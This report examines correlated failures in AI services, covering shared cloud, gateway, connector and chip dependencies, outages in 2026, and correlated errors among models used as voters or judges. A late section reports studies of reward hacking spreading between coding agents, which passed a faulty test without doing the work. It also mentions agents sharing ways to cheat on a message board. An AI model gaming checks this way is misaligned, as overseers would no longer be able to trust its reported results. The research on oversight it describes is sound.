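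These figures are invented, and the real ones could be less favourable to backups, because harmless mistakes also go unreported. A recovery check that touches a live database for a second and changes nothing reveals the same weakness, but it will rarely appear in a public notice. Workday could settle the question for its own service by publishing how often its recovery site has actually taken over and how often a check there has reached live data.

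## AI services: what they share beneath the model

A company that relies on AI can guard against trouble at one model provider by signing up with a second, but this helps only if the failure is in the model provider's part of the system. Completing an employee's request also depends on ordinary cloud, network and login services, few of which the company chose itself.

### The path of one request

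Suppose an employee asks an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, to find customers with unpaid invoices and email them reminders. The request travels as follows:

1. The application, which may be a commercial product or the company's own, combines the request with a list of tools the agent may use.
2. A gateway, if the company has one, chooses a model and forwards the request to its provider.
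3. The model provider checks the customer's credentials, screens the request and runs the model.
4. The provider's software runs in a cloud, either its own or one it rents.
5. The calculations run on specialised chips in that cloud's data centres.
6. The model replies with an instruction such as "search the mailbox". The application passes this to a connector, a program that logs in to the email service and returns the result.

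The agent repeats these steps many times before the reminders go out, so every layer has to work throughout the task. If one layer has two outages a month of two hours each, a question that takes a second to answer has about a 0.6 per cent chance of hitting one, while a six-hour task has about a 2.2 per cent chance.

The layers differ in how much choice a customer has:

| Layer | Alternatives in late 2026 | What limits switching |
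|---|---|---|
| Application | Many | Stored files, permissions and staff habits |
| Gateway | Several hosted services, and free programs that companies run themselves | A company usually has only one in place |
| Model provider | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and others, plus downloadable models | Instructions tested on one model need retesting on another |
| Cloud | Three large providers and many smaller ones | The model provider often decides |
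| Chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD | The model provider or the cloud decides |
| Connector | Often one for each outside service | The company's email is in one place |

### Several models from one provider

The easiest fallback is a different model from the same provider, but the same fault often affects both. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a service that screens requests to all its Gemini models for safety. According to Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026), some requests then made that service lose capacity. Every Gemini model that Google sold through its cloud platform, from version 2.0 to 3.0, returned errors for nearly two hours. Customers with reserved capacity recovered about 20 minutes before those who paid per request.

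Google Cloud reported that its own AI support agent, which runs on Gemini, also failed. The affected locations were all in the Americas, apart from a global address that serves customers anywhere. Customers who could send their requests to a European data centre may therefore have been able to carry on.

Anthropic had at least four outages in August 2026 that affected several Claude models or products at once. The details come from McNeal (2026), in *Is Claude down for you?*, from IsDown's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) and IsDown's *Degraded performance for multiple models* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026):

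| Date | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Up to about 9 hours |
| 16 August | Logins to Claude's website and coding and office tools | 39 minutes |
| 18 August | Five models, later mainly Opus 5 | 2 h 12 min |
| 24 August | Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and others | 2 h 46 min |

Some requests still succeeded during these outages, but a customer who had set Opus 5 as the backup for Fable 5 had little protection on three of the four dates. Anthropic wrote on 24 August that it had identified the cause but did not say what it was, so outsiders can't tell which shared part failed.

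Haranas counts the August outages and a Gemini failure among the year's ten biggest cloud outages. When providers have given a cause, it has usually been a fault in the software around the model. For example, ThousandEyes' *Google Gemini Outage Analysis* (2026) describes two periods on 10 June, lasting about seven hours and two hours, when the Gemini chatbot failed to answer some users. Google attributed the failures to a slow database.

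### Three providers in one morning

Using a second provider avoids these faults unless both providers fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

Each company gave its own explanation, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI reported a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, which ended by 9:16. An outage at the Memphis computing centre of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, disrupted some of the company's services for about three and a half hours.

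SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", which suggests that other companies use the Memphis centre (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). If a rival AI developer was among them, a single fault could explain two of the three outages, but nobody has confirmed this. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the cause was coincidence or an unseen shared dependency.

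The chance of a coincidence depends heavily on when outages happen. Suppose each of three providers has four two-hour outages a month. If the outages are spread evenly over day and night, all three providers will be down at once by chance about once in 56 years. If the outages all fall within American working hours, when demand is high and engineers are changing things, this will happen about once in three and a half years. So coincidence is a reasonable explanation for one morning when all three are down, but a second within a year would make it much less convincing.

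AI services may also be linked without sharing a supplier. When one fails, some of its users move to another, as do programs set to switch automatically. Suppose a large provider handles 60 units of traffic and a smaller one handles 30. If the large one fails and a third of its traffic moves to the smaller one, the smaller one's load rises by two-thirds. The fallback could then cause a cascading failure, much as Microsoft's automatic failover did in November.

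The evidence for this on 3 September is thin. *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* (Schoon, 2026) reported a spike in complaints about Google's Gemini that morning, though Google never reported an outage. The extra traffic may have slowed Gemini for some people, or users may have blamed the wrong service.

In June 2025, blank fields in a policy update crashed the Google Cloud software that checks customers' requests. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the outage affected Google's AI competitor OpenAI. It also affected Cloudflare, disrupting its own customers' services. A company that used OpenAI's models and kept Gemini as a backup would have been relying on Google's infrastructure for part of both.

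### One gateway in front of two vendors

A gateway gives a company one place to connect to many models. The company's programs send every request in one format. The gateway translates each request, sends it to the preferred model and tries another if the first returns an error. It also records spending and holds the passwords, known as keys, for each provider's account.

This makes the gateway a shared component. If it fails, the company loses access to both vendors, even though both are working. An attacker who breaks into it may get the keys to every account. Many gateways are open-source packages that companies install from the same public registries as other software, so the attacks on package maintainers described earlier could reach them too.

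Even a working gateway may fail to switch when it should. During the February Gemini outage, customers who paid per request mostly received error 429, which normally means the customer should slow down. Customers with reserved capacity received error 503, which means the service is unavailable. A gateway set to switch only on error 503 would have kept many customers waiting for a service that was down.

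The backup account also needs a request limit high enough for the company's normal traffic. Providers limit how many requests each customer can send per minute, and the limit is often lower for customers who have spent little. If a company normally sends 1,000 requests a minute to its main provider and its backup account allows 100, nine out of ten requests will fail after the switch. As with the two data lines that each became 70 per cent full, the company appears to have a backup, but it can't carry the full load.

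Companies can also lose independence by buying through a cloud. Google's platform sells Anthropic's Claude as well as Gemini, and a company that buys both there has two model vendors but one cloud account, one login system and one bill. This would have caused no obvious problem in February, when Google listed only Gemini versions as affected. But a fault in the platform's login system could have stopped both.

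### A working model and an unfinished task

An AI agent can fail to finish its task even when its model is working. During the Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026, Claude and ChatGPT could still answer questions, but their connectors to Microsoft 365 stopped working properly.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) warned at 17:52 UTC that requests for email, calendars, Teams chats and documents might fail, 17 minutes after Kentik's data show Exchange traffic starting to collapse. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) reported the same day that new connections to Microsoft might be broken and existing tools were not working as expected. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) found that most of Claude's requests for mail, calendar and search were still failing overnight. OpenAI's incident had been open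 for 11 hours by Friday morning.

Switching from Claude to ChatGPT that afternoon would not have helped the employee with the unpaid invoices, because both companies' connectors led to the same mailbox. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, described the disruption as spreading to third-party AI services, but neither AI company had a fault of its own to repair.

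Connectors have also failed because of problems at the AI companies, or on users' computers:

- On 23 September 2025, ChatGPT's connectors had errors for several hours. Those that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools, took longer to recover (OpenAI's *Increased errors while using Connectors in ChatGPT* (2025)).
- On 22 October 2025, errors affected Claude's connectors along with tools that run on Anthropic's servers (Anthropic's *Elevated errors using Claude.ai connectors, API server tools, and API MCP Connectors* (2025)). Some connectors failed again on 9 April 2026, for about 40 minutes (Anthropic's *Elevated Connector Error Rates* (2026)).
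- In late April 2026, OpenAI found that some business customers' connectors had automatically lost permission to make changes. The agent could read a mailbox but might not be able to send from it. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) shows the incident closing on 5 May, six days after it opened, though administrators could restore the permission themselves.
- In September 2026, a Windows update stopped Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, from running commands on users' computers. Chat still worked for most people, and restarting did not help (Pulsetic's *Degraded functionality for Claude Cowork on Windows* (2026)).

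A provider's uptime figure may not reflect any of this, because the model was answering throughout.

A rough calculation shows how much a second model vendor is worth to someone who needs the whole task done. Mawson cites an independent estimate that OpenAI's services were up 98.31 per cent of the time over 90 days, and Microsoft 365 managed about 99.5 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Assume also that the connector is up 99.5 per cent of the time and the gateway 99.9 per cent, and that the layers fail independently of one another. The agent can then finish its task only when all four work:

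| Model vendors | Hours lost in a 30-day month |
|---|---|
| One | 19.9 |
| Two, sharing 20 per cent of their failures | 10.4 |
| Two, sharing 5 per cent | 8.7 |
| Two, fully independent | 8.1 |
| Three, fully independent | 7.9 |

The second vendor cuts the lost time roughly in half, even when one failure in five has a shared cause. A third saves about 12 minutes a month. After that, nearly all the remaining loss comes from the gateway, the connector and the email service, so a company would gain more from a second way to reach its customers, such as a copy of the customer list outside Microsoft 365 and an account with another email service.

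### Where the tool servers run

Agents that use MCP reach their tools through small servers, many of which anyone on the internet can contact. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 of them, and 76 responded. Of these, 65 were on Cloudflare's network. The resulting Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration, was 0.736, far above the usual thresholds for high concentration.

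That figure mostly reflects how Sohail chose the sample. Of the 179 servers, 150 came from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts tool servers. The other 29 were all the remote servers in the protocol's official registry. All 56 Smithery servers that responded were behind Smithery's own web domain, while none of the 20 official-registry servers that responded were. Sohail acknowledged that Smithery's large share of the sample was partly an artefact of this choice, but still calculated the index for the two groups together.

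The index for the other 20 servers can be worked out from Sohail's counts. If all 56 Smithery servers are on Cloudflare's network, which is likely because they share a domain, then 9 of the other 20 are too. Three more are on Google's network, three on Amazon's, three on a smaller network, and one each on Microsoft's and another. The index is then

(9² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1²) ÷ 20² = 110 ÷ 400 = 0.275

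or 2,750 on the larger scale. Even this is slightly too high, because in a small sample the index counts each server as sharing a network with itself. The chance that two different servers among the 20 share a network is 90 in 380, or about 0.24. The market still looks concentrated, but with 20 servers a few changes of host could move the result a long way.

A server's network address also shows only where a request arrives. Cloudflare can host a tool server or relay requests to one that runs elsewhere, as it does for many websites. A Cloudflare outage like the one in November 2025 could make the server unreachable in either case, but the owner would have to move the program itself only if Cloudflare hosted it.

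More than half of the servers in the sample did not respond. Smithery's listings had the lowest response rate, at 56 of 150, compared with 20 of 29 in the official registry. Anyone who counted every listed server as a possible backup would have counted more than twice as many as responded.

Smithery's size also has a benefit. It required a login on 53 of its 56 servers, compared with 10 of the other 20 in the sample. The logins keep strangers out, but they also stop researchers from checking for tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions that an agent may obey. Researchers could check only seven of the 76 servers, and all seven passed.

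### Losing a vendor by government order

Technical faults usually end within hours or days, but a legal order can remove a vendor for much longer. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep a company's products out of defence systems. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

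A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

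For a defence supplier, the designation is a common-cause failure that spare capacity cannot fix. A supplier that got Claude through both Amazon and Google would be well protected against a cloud outage, but the designation concerns Anthropic itself. Only a model from another developer would help, and the supplier would need to have already tested it. The same is true of any order that names a developer, and the government's argument about control over models could also apply to other companies that run their own models as a service.

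### What several kinds of chip cost

Some providers have built redundancy into the chip layer. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a shortage or defect in one kind need not stop the whole service. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described what this can cost. Three bugs had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September:

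- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic.
- A misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally made the model produce text that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
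- A change to the code that selects each next word exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for TPUs.

Because the bugs overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, users' complaints didn't point to any single cause. Some users noticed a clear decline while others noticed none, and Anthropic's routine tests did not show what users were reporting. A provider that runs six models has six combinations to test if it uses one kind of chip and 18 if it uses three. The US air traffic network had a similar problem with its mix of old and new equipment.

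Using several kinds of chip did limit the damage, since the TPU faults didn't affect requests on other platforms. But a gateway would not have switched away from Claude, because the servers returned normal-looking answers with no error code. Fallback that protects against a model stopping needs a separate quality check to protect against its answers getting worse.

The chip designers also share a supplier. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. A halt at its factories would delay new data centres that rely on any of these chips. Chips already running would keep working, so AI providers would have months to respond.

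### The case that AI has more backups than most services

At the model layer, customers have unusually good alternatives. Several developers sell models that can do much of the same work, and these developers have different staff and software, and mostly different data centres. On 3 September, a company with Gemini as its backup could probably have kept working while the other three were down. A gateway can send the next request to another developer's model, whereas few customers of Exchange Online or Cloudflare's proxy had a second service ready to take over within seconds.

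Switching is also easier than it was for those services because the interfaces are similar. Many providers and gateways accept requests in nearly the same format. MCP, which Anthropic developed and passed to the Linux Foundation, lets the same tool server work with models from different developers. This shared standard carries some risk, since a flaw in its design would affect every vendor's agents, but it also removes a common reason for staying with one supplier. It is harder to make sure that instructions written for one model work on another, but a company can test this in advance. Corey Kirkendoll, whose firm sells Microsoft services, advised treating AI tools like any other critical software and never letting one vendor become a single point of failure (Millward, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*).

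A company can keep a copy of a downloadable model on its own computers, where neither an outage nor a developer's decision can switch it off. Email and cloud services mostly lack this kind of backup. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. That gap hardly matters for a task like sorting invoices. However, the company needs to have suitable chips ready, and a government that bars one developer's models could also bar a Chinese developer's.

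These arguments are strong for the model layer but much weaker for the other layers. Even a company running a downloadable model on its own computers could not have sent the reminders on 12 November if its customers' addresses were in Outlook.

### Measurements over time

Detecting drift requires comparable measurements from two dates, and only the cloud and model layers come close to having them. Synergy's estimates for 2018 and 2025 show that the combined share of the three largest cloud providers grew, but their contribution to the HHI barely changed.

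For model providers, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published estimates of what businesses spend on language models in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025):

| Share of business spending | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Anthropic | 12 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Google | 7 per cent | 21 per cent |
| All others | 31 per cent | 12 per cent |

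No single provider now has half the market, which improves redundancy. But the combined share of the three providers rose from 69 to 88 per cent, at the expense of smaller suppliers. The three contributed about 2,700 to the HHI in 2023 and about 2,800 in 2025. Whether the full index rose or fell depends on the smaller firms' individual shares, but the three providers' contribution alone exceeded the American threshold for high concentration in both years.

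Incident counts are available for more dates but are a poor measure of dependence. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) recorded between 22 and 40 OpenAI incidents a month from April to October 2026. At least one incident was open for 60 per cent of the hours in July but 9 per cent in August, a swing too large for seven months of data to show a trend. The count also includes minor faults, and it tends to rise as a company adds products or reports problems more openly.

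The gateway and connector layers, where a second model vendor helps least, have no comparable series. Sohail's survey of tool servers covers a single date, June 2025. Repeating it with only the official registry would avoid the weighting towards Smithery and be an easy way to find out whether agents' tools are becoming concentrated on fewer networks.

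## AI models that make the same mistakes

If one AI model's servers fail, a company can keep working by switching to a second model. The second model protects against wrong answers only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Developers increasingly rely on models making different mistakes when they have one model check another's work or several models vote on an answer. Software engineers tested the same idea on ordinary programs in the 1980s.

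### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority's output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked separately, all using the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, counting a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a heavily tested reference version.

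The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Four programmers, for example, made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

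Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA experiment did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and also found that the programs failed together. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the tiny failure rates that life-critical systems need.

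Voting still cut the average failure rate from 700 in a million for one program to about 40 for groups of three, a roughly 17-fold improvement. Based on the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published, independent failures would have brought it down to about 1 in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

AI has made it easy to write extra versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

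That ratio looks better than the one from 1986, but a single bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for most of the expected coincidences. Without that program, about 30 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, and the actual count would still be at least 419. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

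Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. About 68 per cent of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but had almost no effect on the mistake that programs shared.

### Three models voting

Suppose three AI models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides:

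| Share of each model's errors that all three make together | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 per cent |
| Half | 5.8 per cent |
| All | 10 per cent |

In the middle row, all three models are wrong together on 5 per cent of questions. On the other 95 per cent, each model errs independently about 5.3 per cent of the time, which brings its total error rate to 10 per cent. Two or more models err on about 0.8 per cent of these remaining questions. Adding voters reduces only this last figure, so a majority vote of a hundred models that shared half their errors would still be wrong at least 5 per cent of the time.

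When a question has many possible answers, models that make different mistakes disagree, and the system can pass the question to a person. If the models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to warn anyone of the mistake.

### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards. The first had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the second had answers from 349 models to 12,032. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

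Two people working separately would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance, because question writers include wrong answers that look plausible. Comparing pairs of models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing them with random picking. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

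In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and the software company Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who bought both models to check one against the other would have found almost no disagreement on these questions, despite using two vendors.

Newer studies find that mixing models helps, though much less than independence would:

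- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have given. When one model wrote every version, voting delivered less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.
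- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. That is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, so measuring pairs can make a large group look safer than it is.

Chen also found that at least one model correctly answered each of 130 science questions. That result seems to depend on the multiple-choice format. With four options, at least one of 67 models guessing at random would almost certainly get any given question right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same 12.7 per cent of the questions.

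Two models' errors can be nearly uncorrelated in one study and strongly correlated in another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks (0.12, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), while a group of other models had correlations averaging 0.90. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 568 forecasting questions. The average among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The studies may have used different versions of the models, and they measured different kinds of error. A company that wants to use a second model as a check should therefore compare the two on its own tasks.

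### Models that judge other models

AI developers often use models to grade answers because people are slow and expensive. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. They measured the similarity between two models by how often their answers matched, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict.

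All nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model did worse on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 41 per cent to the Llama model's 51. Preventing models from judging their own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

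A panel of judges adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

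At that correlation between the judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member was right more often than the panel.

Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so a model marked wrong on an ambiguous sentence may have given the minority's answer. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same measure.

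Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 downloadable models and used the following formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each checker is wrong 10 per cent of the time, that lowers the chance of a joint mistake from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting each checker's error rate to 8 per cent achieves the same. In the actual tests, pairing across families changed the rate of joint mistakes by less than one percentage point, down with one method of reading the models' judgements and up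 with another.

### When every employer uses the same model

Shared errors can also do harm when the models belong to different organisations. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with many computers running the same software. Kim and colleagues credit much of the theory to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. In that paper, firms that share a hiring algorithm can all end up with worse hires, even though the algorithm is more accurate than their own judgement.

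A small invented example shows how. Two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, one of whom is clearly the best, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A firm can use its own recruiter, who ranks the best applicant first 60 per cent of the time, or an algorithm that does so 80 per cent of the time. Whenever either one misses the best applicant, it ranks that person last. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently, but two firms with the algorithm get the same ranking. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best applicant:

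| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 42 per cent | 36 per cent |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 56 per cent | 40 per cent |

Each firm is more likely to hire the best applicant if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of hiring that person, compared with 42 per cent if both had kept their recruiters. The chance is lower because the algorithm overlooks the best applicant 20 per cent of the time, and both firms then miss out, whereas two recruiters both overlook that person only 16 per cent of the time.

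The best arrangement overall is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other a recruiter, which gets the applicant hired 92 per cent of the time, but the firm with the recruiter would gain by switching to the algorithm. The result also depends on the algorithm's accuracy. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms using separate recruiters.

In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues raised a related concern, that a shared model could reject the same person everywhere. Kim and colleagues tested this with real résumés and job descriptions. They simulated up to 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model,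 75 per cent would get none, since the firms would all interview the same people. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was a mistake.

When Kim and colleagues added a limited number of jobs to their simulation, sharing a model had some advantages. Applicants whom the shared model ranked highly could choose among several offers, so those who found work got jobs they liked better on average. Among the options involving AI, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from several developers, because those models' greater accuracy mattered more than the similarity of their errors.

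### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams can also copy one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which means passing a check without doing the work it is supposed to measure. In 17 experiments with six models, about 20,000 agents wrote code for a task with a faulty automated test. They were told not to work around the test but could report it. In the team experiments, each agent also saw its teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

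Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports that 33 per cent of agents cheated when the record was empty, and 94 per cent did when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat. When the record contained only legitimate work, 4 per cent cheated, which suggests that agents follow good examples as well as bad ones. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread of cheating.

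In several of the experiments, Vaid planted a real cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time, so the difference in behaviour came from what the agents saw, which is good evidence of contagion. But the agents also shared a weakness, since a third of them cheated with no example to follow. At that rate, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that none of seven agents working separately would cheat. Planting a cheat in an experiment therefore speeds up something that would probably happen anyway.

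The models also differed in how easily they followed a bad example. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. The pattern resembles the Exchange Online outage, in which failover moved the load from server to server, but the servers went down only because they shared a defect. Including some resistant models in a team should slow the spread of cheating, provided their warnings reach the other models.

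Outside the laboratory, the two causes are harder to separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. The foundation cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the posts may mainly have encouraged what they were already doing.

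### Why models converge, and what separates them

Models may be alike partly because developers train them with similar methods and on largely the same public text, so an error or gap in that text can reach all of them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with ability among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary tests suggested that a different internal architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

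Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, which could pass on the other model's mistakes directly. Goel and colleagues tried to limit this effect by comparing only models from different developers, but a developer can also train on a rival's output. Neither their study nor Kim's measures how much of the similarity this practice causes.

Better models might also appear more alike because they get the easy questions right and miss only the misleading ones. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests difficulty is not the main reason.

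In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the prompt or the programming language helped little, while changing the model helped more. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, the larger models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed from the smaller models' mistakes, which gives developers a reason to value variety.

A check that isn't a language model can be even more independent. Running a program reveals some errors no matter how many models have approved it. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. A model judges a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. The test can't catch a model that confidently rejects the true statement and accepts the false one.

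### Whether similarity has risen over time

The usual evidence that AI models are growing more similar is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this pattern after sorting 130 models into five groups by accuracy. Kim and colleagues found it too and inferred that newer models may be converging. This is plausible because models have become more accurate over the years, but neither study tracks similarity by release date, so they don't establish that models have become more similar over time.

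Even if AI models' errors are becoming more similar, models may be wrong together less often because each makes fewer errors. Suppose two older models are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, both are wrong on about 13 per cent of questions. If two newer models are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on only 2.6 per cent. The newer pair is much safer overall, but when one model is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too (52 per cent of the time instead of 44).

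This matters most to people who stop checking answers when models agree. They would see fewer errors each year and might reasonably cut back on human review, but the remaining errors would be those a second model was least likely to catch. Leaderboards already store each model's answer to each question, so their operators could test whether models' mistakes are becoming more alike by comparing the best models of each year on the same questions.

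## Banks and the cloud: whether a shared provider is safer, and the rules that followed

A cloud provider may fail less often than a bank's own computers, but its failures affect many banks at once. European and British regulators have responded by supervising the largest technology suppliers directly. Campaigners in the United States would rather use competition law to make those suppliers less dominant.

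### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each run their own systems, and each is down 0.3 per cent of the time, at unrelated moments. On average 0.3 firms are down. All 100 are working for about 74 per cent of the year, and ten or more are down together for less than a thousandth of a second. Then all of them move to one provider that is down 0.1 per cent of the time:

| | Own systems | One shared provider |
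|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms down | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hours a year each firm is down | 26 | 9 |
| Hours a year with three or more firms down | 31 | 9 |
| Hours a year with all 100 down | 0 | 9 |

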